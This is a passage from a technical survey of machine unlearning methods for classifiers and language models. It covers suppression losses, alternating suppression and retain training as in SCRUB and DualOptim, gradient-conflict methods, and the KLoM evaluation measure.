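$$L_f = -\sum_{k \neq y} \log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

The gradient on the true logit is $(K-1)p_y$, which shrinks as $p_y$ falls. The loss has its minimum, $(K-1)\log(K-1)$, when the true label has probability zero and the wrong labels are equally likely. This avoids the confident prediction of a single wrong label that gradient ascent produces, but the true label can still be identified as the least likely one.

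Other losses change the true label's probability and leave the rest of the prediction largely as it was. *CE-U* removes the true label from the model's current prediction, rescales the rest to sum to one, and trains towards the result. For logits $(2, 1, 0)$, the target is $(0, 0.73, 0.27)$. The push on the true logit is $p_y$, so it starts at 0.665, twice the push from ascent, and fades as $p_y$ falls. The gradient is the same as that of $-\log(1 - p_y)$, a loss whose minimum is zero. The true label again ends up least likely.

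Uniform-target self-distillation, which Glarou and Jaggi also tested, gives the true label a target of $1/K$ and keeps the other labels' probabilities in the same proportions, so the target in the example is $(0.33, 0.49, 0.18)$. UNDIAL lowers the true token's logit in the original model's prediction and trains the model towards the softmax of the result. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for comparing these methods, describes UNDIAL as a way to avoid the instability of earlier losses. Both methods preserve the relative probabilities of the wrong answers, which can be a clue to the right one.

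Di and colleagues combine ascent with a pull towards all the wrong labels. For a smoothing strength $a > 0$, their suppression loss is

$$L_f = -\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{K}a\right)\ell_y + \frac{a}{K} \sum_{k \neq y} \ell_k$$

where $\ell_k = -\log p_k$. The second term counters ascent's tendency to load one wrong label, but the first still has no floor. When the task was to forget a whole ImageNet category, the resulting classifier differed from the retrained reference by an average of 2.23 percentage points across their measures.

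### Comparing predictions with another model

A suppression loss can use a model's predictions in place of labels. SCRUB's suppression loss, for example, uses the frozen original model as a teacher, with predictions $p_0$:

$$L_f = -D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Each step changes logit $k$ in proportion to $p_{\theta,k} - p_{0,k}$. The model and the teacher start out identical, so the gradient is zero until a retain step or some randomness in training separates them. Later, as the model's probability for the teacher's top answer approaches zero, the size of the push on that answer's logit approaches the probability the teacher gave it, so the push does not fade. Like gradient ascent, this loss has no lower bound. It needs no labels, but because it only pushes the model away from the teacher, it can improve predictions where the teacher was wrong.

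Zhang and colleagues doubt that divergence from the original model is worth maximising. On TOFU it grew very large under gradient ascent, while under NPO it settled at a moderate level and the answers remained fluent. *f-SCRUB* (Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, 2025) replaces KL divergence with other $f$-divergences, the wider family it belongs to. Some of these are bounded, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds $\log 2$.

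Distilling from a weaker teacher $p_w$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$L_f = D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_w)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model matches the teacher. Glarou and Jaggi used either an early checkpoint of the same model or a small model trained on the filtered corpus as the teacher. Early in training, language models predict mostly from the frequencies of words and short phrases, so an early checkpoint's predictions are generic but still recognisable as language. Using a teacher requires an extra pass through it, and the model can keep anything the teacher has learned. Glarou and Jaggi also tried replacing the teacher with the current model after every suppression step. This keeps the teacher's general abilities up to date, but any protected knowledge that survives one step becomes part of the next target.

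### Losses on internal representations

A network turns each input into a series of vectors, its internal representations, before it produces logits. A developer can suppress information in these representations instead of in the output.

Some licensing methods enlarge the distance between the representations of retained and protected images. They measure it by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each group to similarity between the groups:

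$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are representations of retained examples, $b$ and $b'$ are representations of protected ones, and $k$ is a similarity function. If $k$ ranges from 0 to 1, as the common Gaussian kernel does, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2. Maximising it requires no labels.

However, distance alone does not destroy information. A network could add the same vector to every protected representation, which would give a large MMD but leave cats and dogs as easy to separate as before. The original non-transferable learning method therefore combined MMD with a loss on the output. NTP, a method described in Hong and colleagues' survey, addresses the weakness more directly by bringing the average representations of different protected categories closer together and spreading out the examples within each category,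 but it needs labels.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) steers the protected representations towards one random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the full loss as

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_p}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the representation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The second part holds retained representations near their original values. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the first part in two. For $m$ protected representations with mean $\bar{h}$,

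$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|h_i - c\,u\|^2 = \|\bar{h} - c\,u\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2$$

The first term on the right moves the average of the protected representations, which, as with MMD, need not remove any information. The second pushes all of those representations toward being the same. If it reached zero, later layers could not distinguish one protected input from another at those positions. In practice, training doesn't bring it to zero, and the small differences that remain can still carry information.

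RMU needs no labels for the protected data, but Wang and colleagues found it sensitive to its settings. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a middle layer worked better than an early or late one, and a poor choice of $c$ could have the opposite of the intended effect. Collapse can also spread beyond the data it is meant for. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget 256 of the occupations while keeping the majors. RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing, but it also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, even after the researchers tuned the layer and other settings.

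Their own method, PINT, brought the occupations down about as far and kept the majors at 97%. It penalises statistical dependence between each final-layer representation and the token that follows it. The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for $m$ positions is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(AHBH)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the similarity between representations $i$ and $j$, $B_{ij}$ is 1 if their next tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and multiplying by the matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The estimated HSIC is high when similar representations tend to have the same next token. With suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the next token are independent.

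Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy on protected tokens can exceed a guessing baseline by at most $C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$. The factor $C_\theta$ depends on how abruptly predictions change between nearby representations. It could grow as HSIC shrinks, but in their experiments this never cancelled the benefit of a smaller HSIC. They also prove that a small RMU loss implies a small HSIC. The reverse is not true, because representations can remain varied without predicting the next token. PINT acts only on the final layer, so earlier layers may still hold the information.

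The table compares only the suppression terms. A retain term may need its own extra model. For language models, the "labels" are the actual next tokens in the text.

| Suppression loss | Has a lower bound? | Needs protected labels? | Needs a second model? | Information left in the output at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | Yes | No | Right answer has the lowest probability |
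| Truncated ascent | Yes | Yes | No | Favours likely wrong answers |
| Divergence from uniform | Yes | No | No | None |
| Wrong label by a fixed rule | Yes | Yes | No | All of it, for anyone who knows the rule |
| Inverse cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | No | Right answer has the lowest probability |
| Edited prediction (UNDIAL) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the original | Relative likelihood of the wrong answers |
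| Divergence from a frozen teacher | No for KL | No | Yes, the original | Teacher's favourite becomes unlikely |
| Distillation from a weaker teacher | Yes | No | Yes, the teacher | Whatever the teacher knows |
| NPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, the original | Protected answer is unusually unlikely |
| Maximising MMD | Yes, with a bounded kernel | No | No | Possibly all of it |
| RMU | Yes | No | No | None if the collapse is complete |
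| PINT | Yes | Yes | No | None if independence is complete |

### Recent comparisons

In 2024, NPO with a retain term was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' tests that could forget 10% of the TOFU authors convincingly and stay useful. Later work has overtaken that result. Wang and colleagues compared losses on forgetting 5% of the authors, with a KL retain term throughout. The extraction score is higher when the original answers are easier to get out of the model, so it should be high for retained authors and low for protected ones. These are their results for Llama-2-7B:

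| Loss | Retained authors | Protected authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ascent weighted by confidence | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Weighting individual tokens preserved far more of the score on the retained data than weighting whole answers did, but even the best result lost about 40% of it. The ranking changes when the goal is to resemble the retrained reference model. Ordinary NPO did better on that test than either token-weighted loss, possibly because the token-weighted losses suppressed the answers further than retraining would.

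The results of comparisons like this can depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore tested about 2,400 settings across eight benchmarks and compared each method's whole trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. A score of 1 means that a method reached the forgetting target with no loss of usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, while the six older methods, including ascent, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU, each averaged 0.90 or less.

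PINT's lead over the other methods was largest when the model had to forget random noise that the researchers had planted in its training data. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with 63% for the best alternative. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points. But when the model had to forget the facts in a set of BBC articles, every method reduced its usefulness by at least a third before it answered as poorly as the retrained reference.

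In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) measured how much knowledge each loss leaves in a model. They copied internal representations from 150 unlearned models into the original model and checked whether it could still produce the forgotten answers. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means as little remains as in the retrained reference. With each method's best settings, ascent with a retain term scored 0.52, NPO 0.62, RMU 0.67 and SimNPO 0.74. Training on "I don't know" scored 0.25. In one model trained this way, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 but people's names and book titles scored below 0.05, so the training had mostly changed the output rather than removing the knowledge.

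UNDIAL had the highest score, 0.87, but came seventh of eight overall because membership inference could easily distinguish it from the retrained reference. Training settings mattered as well as the choice of loss. Raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased its score by 0.20.

All three comparisons began with a model that had already learned the protected material. When Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression during pretraining instead, plain gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than six bounded losses, possibly because the ordinary training between ascent steps kept repairing the model's other predictions.

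## Alternating between suppression and ordinary training

In a joint update, a developer adds the suppression loss $L_f$ and the retain loss $L_r$ and takes every gradient step on the sum. A developer can instead alternate, taking some steps on $L_f$ alone, then some on $L_r$ alone, and repeating. SCRUB, whose suppression loss the previous section described, is a useful example of alternating because Kurmanji and colleagues tried joint updates first and explain why they gave them up.

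### How SCRUB works

SCRUB's full objective adds two retain terms to its suppression loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{P_r}\big[D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P_r}\big[\ell\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P_p}\big[D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

On retained data, the term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the model's predictions close to the frozen teacher's predictions $p_0$, and the term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps them close to the true labels.

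When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised this whole expression at once, the loss oscillated. They suspect that moving towards the teacher on some images interferes with moving away from it on others. Their remedy resembles one from generative adversarial networks, where an image generator trains against a discriminator that tries to spot its fakes, and the discriminator takes several steps for each step of the generator. SCRUB separates its two objectives in a similar way:

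1. Copy the original model.
2. Train for one epoch on the forget set, raising the divergence from the teacher.
3. Train for one epoch on the retain set, lowering the two retain terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of suppression epochs.
5. Finish with any remaining retain epochs.

The printed pseudocode leaves out the line that advances the epoch counter, so anyone who implements it has to add one.

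Alternating one epoch of suppression with one epoch of ordinary training can produce very unequal numbers of updates. To make a model forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, Kurmanji and colleagues used batches of 16 forget images and 64 retained ones. With 39,900 retained images, each cycle had 7 suppression steps and 624 retain steps. They chose the batch sizes partly to control these numbers. They also cut the learning rate tenfold during training and describe this as crucial for controlling the oscillation, so alternating had reduced the oscillation without removing it.

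In tests on a small version of CIFAR-10 with five categories, suppression epochs alone damaged accuracy on retained and unseen images. With too few suppression epochs, the error on the forget set rose and then fell again as retain training continued. A longer run of strictly alternating epochs, without the final retain epochs, never reached a good balance. Dropping the true-label term from the retain loss hurt results slightly. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ mattered less, and retained error stayed low for all values between 0.1 and 3.

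The main comparison is with a joint method that subtracts the cross-entropy on the forget set from the cross-entropy on the retain set. These are the error rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Data to forget | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images of one category | Retrained reference | 29.7% | 0.0% | 17.4% |
| | Joint | 53.7% | 4.1% | 22.7% |
| | SCRUB | 70.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
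| A whole category | Retrained reference | 100% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| | Joint | 91.3% | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| | SCRUB | 100% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

SCRUB forgot more and did less damage in both cases. It also did much better than the joint method on the mislabelled images described earlier. Its error on new images from the two confused categories was 15.1%, almost the same as the retrained reference's. It ran about two to eight times as fast as retraining.

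These results don't show that alternating was the reason, because the two methods also use different losses. On the small five-category dataset, the joint method matched SCRUB's 41% error on the forget set and also kept retained error at zero. SCRUB did not always produce high error. On a set of celebrity faces, it raised the error on some of one person's photographs, which it was meant to forget, to only 4.7%.

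### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Where high error would expose deleted data to membership inference, Kurmanji and colleagues go back to an earlier checkpoint. They choose it without having to retrain anything:

1. Collect held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, such as cats.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save the model after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the held-out images.
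4. Go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that number.

The idea is that the final model has forgotten as much as it will, so if it still recognises some held-out cats, that must be because of what it learned from the retained data. A retrained model should recognise deleted cats about as often as the final model recognises held-out ones. This assumes that suppression has not damaged the model's ability to recognise cats in general. If it has, the target error will be too high.

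With a ResNet, rewinding cut the error on a hundred deleted images from 72% to 19%, well below the retrained reference model's 29%, and the result varied a lot between runs. With another architecture, the error fell from 33% to 26%, close to the reference's 27%. With only one checkpoint per epoch, there are few to choose from when the error changes quickly. Rewinding also can't help when SCRUB ends with too little error, which Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge can happen because they tuned it to protect accuracy on the retained data.

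### How later work rates SCRUB

Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025), in *DualOptim*, tested SCRUB against newer methods. They averaged each model's differences from the retrained reference on four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the success of a membership inference attack. When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, SCRUB's average difference was 2.3 percentage points. That was smaller than for gradient ascent (5.4) and training on random labels (2.8), but SFRon, a later method that also alternates, came within 0.5.

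SCRUB did worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, its average difference was 8.5 points, and the attack succeeded on 71% of the forgotten images, compared with 42% for the retrained reference. On TinyImageNet, its difference was 6.8 points, slightly worse than the 6.5 from training further on only the retained data. But SCRUB was more consistent than SFRon across five random forget sets from CIFAR-10, with an average standard deviation of 0.4 points compared with 2.3.

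This comparison rewards resemblance to a retrained model, so the low ranking matters much less for a developer who wants maximal error.

### What one cycle does to the parameters

A short calculation shows how alternating differs from a joint update. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the suppression and retain losses at $\theta$, and let $H_r$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes its curvature. A suppression step with step size $\eta_f$ gives

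$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_f g_f$$

The retain step that follows uses the gradient at $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. To first order, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\nabla L_r(\theta') \approx g_r - \eta_f H_r g_f$$

After a retain step with step size $\eta_r$, the parameters are therefore

$$\theta'' = \theta - \eta_f g_f - \eta_r g_r + \eta_f \eta_r H_r g_f + O(\eta_r \eta_f^2)$$

Without the last two terms, this is the joint update. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) uses the same expansion for successive steps on any two tasks.

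The extra term $\eta_f \eta_r H_r g_f$ cancels part of the suppression step. It cancels a larger share in directions where the retain loss curves more sharply, and none where the loss is flat. If the retain loss is quadratic, $k$ retain steps multiply the distance from its minimum by $(1 - \eta_r h)^k$ in a direction with curvature $h$. With $\eta_r = 0.1$, ten steps remove 65% of a displacement where the curvature is 1, but only 1% where it is 0.01. Retain steps therefore tend to undo the parts of the suppression that harmed retained data and leave the rest in place.

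A model with one parameter shows what happens when no flat direction exists. Let the retained loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$ and the protected loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 0.8)^2$, and use gradient ascent on the protected loss with a step size of 0.1 for everything. The two kinds of step are

$$\text{suppression: } \theta \leftarrow 1.1\,\theta - 0.08 \qquad\qquad \text{retain: } \theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1$$

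The joint objective is the retained loss minus the protected loss, which simplifies to $0.18 - 0.2\theta$. This is a straight line with no minimum, so joint updates raise $\theta$ by 0.02 at every step, forever. Alternating single steps gives

$$\theta'' = \theta + 0.02 - 0.01(\theta - 0.8)$$

The last term is the curvature correction, which grows with $\theta$ until it cancels the drift of 0.02 at $\theta = 2.8$. Alternating therefore creates a resting point that the objective doesn't have. The resting point is at $\theta = 0.8 + 0.2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 would move it to 20.8.

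Each schedule in the table settles into a repeating cycle. For comparison, training on the retained loss alone would end at $\theta = 1$, with a retained loss of zero and a protected loss of 0.020.

| Steps in each cycle | Point in the cycle | $\theta$ | Retained loss | Protected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 suppression, 1 retain | After retain | 2.80 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 10 suppression, 10 retain | After suppression | 4.33 | 5.56 | 6.24 |
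| 10 suppression, 10 retain | After retain | 2.16 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 1 suppression, 4 retain | After retain | 1.05 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

The expansion works for single steps but fails for long blocks. If we treat ten steps of size 0.1 as one step of size 1, the formula predicts that every cycle will end at $\theta = 1$, but it ends at 2.16. The formula uses gradients measured at the start, but ascent makes the protected gradient grow by a tenth at every step. Ten ascent steps multiply the distance from 0.8 by 2.59, while one step of ten times the size would double it. In a neural network, the curvature also changes during a block, and one of SCRUB's retain epochs can contain hundreds of steps.

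In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested how far the expansion can be trusted in ordinary training. He compared networks that learned task A and then task B with networks that learned them in the opposite order. For one small step on each task, the expansion predicted the difference in their weights to within about 1%. He then trained for several hundred steps per task and checked whether the same quantity, measured early on, could rank pairs of tasks by the final difference in weights. On three datasets that the networks learned well, the rank correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. He trained both tasks with ordinary descent, so the predictions may be worse with ascent, which amplifies any error.

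Alternating between two ordinary tasks is much safer. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) proves that a linear classifier trained on several tasks in repeated blocks approaches the joint-training solution. In the one-parameter example, descent on both losses would keep $\theta$ between 0.8 and 1 for any block length. With ascent on one of them, the final $\theta$ depends on the schedule, and under some schedules $\theta$ never converges. For example, two suppression steps for every retain step would send $\theta$ to infinity, because $1.1^2 \times 0.9$ is greater than 1.

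### Choosing a schedule

The ratio of suppression to retain steps has the largest effect in the example. Four retain steps per suppression step keep the retained loss almost at zero, but the protected loss is only 0.031, barely above the 0.020 that ordinary training would give. The example's single parameter affects both kinds of data, so keeping the retained loss low means giving up suppression. A real network has many more parameters, so a retain-heavy schedule can still suppress the protected data through directions that matter little to the retained data. That would explain why SCRUB could use about 90 retain steps for each suppression step and still raise the error to 70%. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio in pretraining was fifty to one.

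Changing the step sizes has much the same effect as changing the ratio. One suppression step of size 0.025 followed by one retain step of size 0.1 settles at $\theta = 1.06$, close to the 1.05 from four retain steps per suppression step, and needs fewer updates per cycle. But the right suppression step size is hard to guess. When Zhong and colleagues tuned SCRUB for random forget sets, they kept the retain step size at 0.0001 on three datasets of small images. The best suppression step size was also 0.0001 when the forget set was a tenth of CIFAR-10, but about a sixth of that when it was half of CIFAR-10, and less than a tenth of that when it was a tenth of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

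Block length matters even when the ratio stays the same. With ten steps of each kind, the model's retained loss is eight times as high at one end of the cycle as at the other. A developer who uses long blocks therefore has to choose the stopping point carefully. Shorter blocks make the result less sensitive to that choice. Zhong and colleagues describe a general procedure that alternates a few minibatches from the forget set with a few from the retain set, so neither block has to be a full epoch.

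Extra retain steps at the end restore accuracy on the retained data, but they can also undo the suppression. Ten of them would take $\theta$ from 2.8 to 1.63, lowering the retained loss from 1.62 to 0.20 and the protected loss from 2.00 to 0.34. In a network, whether the extra steps help more than they hurt depends on how much of the suppression lies in directions where the retained loss is flat. The developer can check this by measuring both losses after every few final steps. Six of SCRUB's twelve published settings used equal numbers of suppression and retain epochs, so they had no extra retain epochs at the end. The other six had between one and five.

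Most runs stop long before they settle. From $\theta = 1$, twenty cycles of single steps reach only 1.33, less than a fifth of the way to 2.8. Some of the effect that appears to come from the ratio therefore comes from the limit on the number of cycles. Kurmanji and colleagues stopped training once the forget error had risen without harm to the retain error, which usually took a few epochs. For privacy, they then applied the rewind rule. If the aim is chance-level output, the developer could instead save a checkpoint after each retain block and pick the one closest to chance among those with acceptable retained accuracy. That choice needs separate validation data from both distributions, since a checkpoint can look good on the training samples by luck.

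### When the optimiser remembers the other objective

The calculations so far assume that each step depends only on the current gradient. Most optimisers also keep a memory. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves the parameters along that sum:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m$$

If both objectives share the momentum buffer $m$ and the coefficient $\mu$ is 0.9, a retain step carries 90% of the momentum left by the suppression step before it, so it continues part of the damage it is meant to repair. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so large suppression gradients can shrink the retain steps that follow.

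DualOptim gives each objective its own optimiser, with separate momentum. Zhong and colleagues use Adam for suppression and keep the original training optimiser for the retain steps. They chose Adam because they found that gradients on the forget set were larger and more erratic. They prove that separate momentum gives a lower worst-case variance in the parameters, assuming that the gradients of the two objectives are uncorrelated. After one cycle with $\mu = 0.9$, noise in the suppression gradient contributes 3.61 times as much to this worst-case variance under shared momentum as under separate momentum, because shared momentum applies the same suppression gradient again during the retain step. So part of the advantage is that separate momentum moves the parameters less in the same number of steps.

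SCRUB differed from the retrained reference by an average of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, and adding DualOptim reduced this to 0.9. On TinyImageNet, the difference fell only from 6.8 to 6.3. Zhong and colleagues also compared several combinations of optimisers for SFRon on CIFAR-10. SGD here means gradient descent on minibatches with momentum.

| Suppression steps | Retain steps | Memory | Average difference from retraining | Average standard deviation |
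|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | SGD | Shared | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| SGD | SGD | Separate | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Adam | Adam | Shared | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Adam | Adam | Separate | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam | SGD | Separate | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Separating the memories hardly helped with SGD, but with Adam it more than halved the difference and halved the variation between forget sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from using Adam with a separate memory for the suppression steps.

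For language models, the evidence for alternating is stronger than the evidence for separate optimisers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared joint and alternating updates with the same losses in *DualOptim+*, which the SCRUB experiments had not done. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget 10% of the TOFU authors by pushing its predictions towards the uniform distribution. Alternating raised the model's usefulness score from 61 to 75 out of 100, while the forgetting score fell only from 97.7 to 96.9. But in the 2025 experiments with a smaller model and "I don't know" answers, alternating improved forgetting but not usefulness, and it did slightly worse overall than joint updates when the task was to forget just 1% of the authors.

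In the 2026 tests on TOFU, adding separate optimisers to alternating updates helped little and sometimes did harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to forget twenty real people, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to 64% with alternating updates and a shared optimiser, and to 37% with separate ones. Zhong and colleagues measured the gradients of the two objectives and found that their directions didn't always conflict, especially later in training. When they don't conflict, keeping the optimisers' memories fully separate discards information useful to both objectives.

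DualOptim+ therefore keeps one shared memory $B$ of all the gradients, plus a memory of how each objective's gradients differ from $B$ ($\Delta_f$ for suppression and $\Delta_r$ for retention). A suppression step uses $B + \Delta_f$ and a retain step uses $B + \Delta_r$. If the gradients agree, the differences shrink to zero and the method behaves like ordinary alternation. If they oppose each other in the right proportion, $B$ shrinks to zero and the method behaves like DualOptim. In the test with real people, DualOptim+ kept the mathematics score at 73%, but the trivia score fell from 51% to 28%, compared with 38% under plain alternation. It also needs three times as much optimiser memory as Adam, although 8-bit storage brings this below Adam's usual amount.

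### Steering around the conflict

Instead of letting retain steps repair the damage, a developer can change the suppression step so that it does less damage in the first place. The gradients conflict when $g_f \cdot g_r < 0$, since a small step on one loss then raises the other. Projection removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

A small step along $-\tilde{g}_f$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Curvature can still raise this loss, and $g_r$ comes from one minibatch, so the step may also raise the loss on retained data outside that batch. In the one-parameter example, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions once $\theta$ exceeds 1, so projection removes the whole suppression step.

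Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, encourage agreement between the gradients indirectly. Their method takes a trial retain step, evaluates the suppression loss at the point it reaches, and uses the result to update the original parameters. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta) + L_f\big(\theta - a\, g_r(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; \min_\theta\; L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta) - a\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

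where $a$ is the size of the trial step. The approximation on the right is another Taylor expansion. Its last term rewards parameters at which the two gradients point the same way, so that a step on either loss helps both. In the one-parameter example with $a = 0.1$, the exact objective has a minimum at $\theta = 1.95$, where the joint objective had none.

Ordinary alternation already contains a weak form of this reward. If a schedule takes the suppression step first half the time and the retain step first the other half, and both have step size $\eta$, the average extra term in the expansion is

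$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \big(H_r g_f + H_f g_r\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \nabla (g_f \cdot g_r)$$

This pushes the parameters towards agreement between the gradients, as the trial step does, but its strength depends on the learning rate. Dherin shows that finite joint steps instead drift towards regions where the gradients conflict, compared with an idealised continuous descent. Both effects are small when the learning rate is small, so they can explain only part of the gap between joint and alternating updates in the language-model tests.

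Patel and Qiu found that the gradients in one late layer of a ResNet agreed more under their method than under a joint objective. After forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, their model differed from the retrained reference by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for Scissor Hands, which uses projection, and 2.2 for SalUn, which minimises a weighted sum of the losses. The advantage was less consistent for larger forget sets. When the forget set was half of CIFAR-10, SalUn came closer to the reference (2.2 points against 2.6). When it was half of CIFAR-100, their method had the smallest average difference, but its accuracy on the retained images was only 87%, against almost 100% for the reference and 99% for SalUn.

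The trial step is a cheap approximation to a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The inner problem is to minimise the retain loss, and the outer problem is to choose the solution with the lowest suppression loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_r(\theta')$$

The outer problem has a choice only if the retain loss has many equally good minima, as it can in the overparameterised networks that Block and colleagues study. In the one-parameter example, the only minimum is $\theta = 1$, so the outer problem cannot suppress anything.

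A constrained formulation allows a stated amount of damage instead:

$$\max_\theta\; R_p(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_r(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The developer sets $\varepsilon$, the highest acceptable retained loss, and the training procedure balances the objectives. A standard way to do this is to minimise $-R_p(\theta) + \mu\,(R_r(\theta) - \varepsilon)$ while adjusting the weight $\mu$. The weight rises when the retained loss is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the loss is below it. In the example, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ gives $\theta = 1.2$, a protected loss of 0.08 and a final weight of $\mu = 2$. If the steps are small enough for the procedure to settle, the point where it settles no longer depends on the step size or the ratio of steps. In a deep network neither loss has this simple shape, so the procedure can oscillate as SCRUB's joint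 loss did. The limit also holds only for the retained data that the developer measures.

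## When suppressing one distribution damages the other

How much retained accuracy a developer loses depends on the data as well as on the schedule. Suppose a linear model gives an example $x$ the score $\theta \cdot x$. The smallest change to $\theta$ that lowers this score by $\delta$ is $-\delta x / \|x\|^2$, which changes the score of a retained example $x'$ by

$$-\delta\, \frac{x \cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}$$

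In this simplest form of entanglement, if both vectors have length 1, the retained score falls by $0.9\,\delta$ when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, but by only $0.1\,\delta$ when the cosine is 0.1. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters takes the place of $x$. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) traces collateral damage through "retain cross-leverage", a matrix of effects on retained outputs.

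Retain steps can repair the damage only if some change to the parameters affects one example and not the other. With a cosine of 0.9, such a change exists, but it must be 2.3 times as large to lower the protected score by the same amount, so it is likely to disturb other examples more. If the two examples are identical, no such change exists. *UNO* (2025), which studies generative models, finds that simply alternating ascent and descent does not prevent models from severely forgetting retained data.

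### Runs that barely moved or broke the model

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence between the forget set and the retained data explains why ascent so often fails to reproduce retraining. The researchers trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried to make them forget nine sets of 10 to 500 images, using ascent alone in 35 settings and ascent combined with retain steps in 48.

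The researchers chose three of the forget sets at random. For the other six, they used estimates of how much each training image affects the model's prediction on every other training image. They found the main patterns in these estimates (the principal components) and chose the images that fitted the first or second pattern most strongly. These sets tend to contain similar images, such as dogs facing the same way.

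To score each run, they used the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM, from *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024). An image's margin is how far the score of the right label exceeds the scores of the wrong ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train 100 models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train another 100 models without the forget set.
3. For each image, sort the margins from each group of models into 20 bins.
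4. Compute the divergence between the two histograms.

In symbols, if $P_x(b)$ is the share of retrained models whose margin on image $x$ falls in bin $b$, and $Q_x(b)$ is the share of unlearned models, then

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b P_x(b) \log \frac{P_x(b)}{Q_x(b)}$$

A score of zero means the two groups behave alike on that image. Empty bins get a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reported the 95th percentile separately for the forget, retained and validation images, because an average can be good even when a few images are badly matched. The measure takes a lot of compute, and they found that the margins became stable only with about 80 models in each group.

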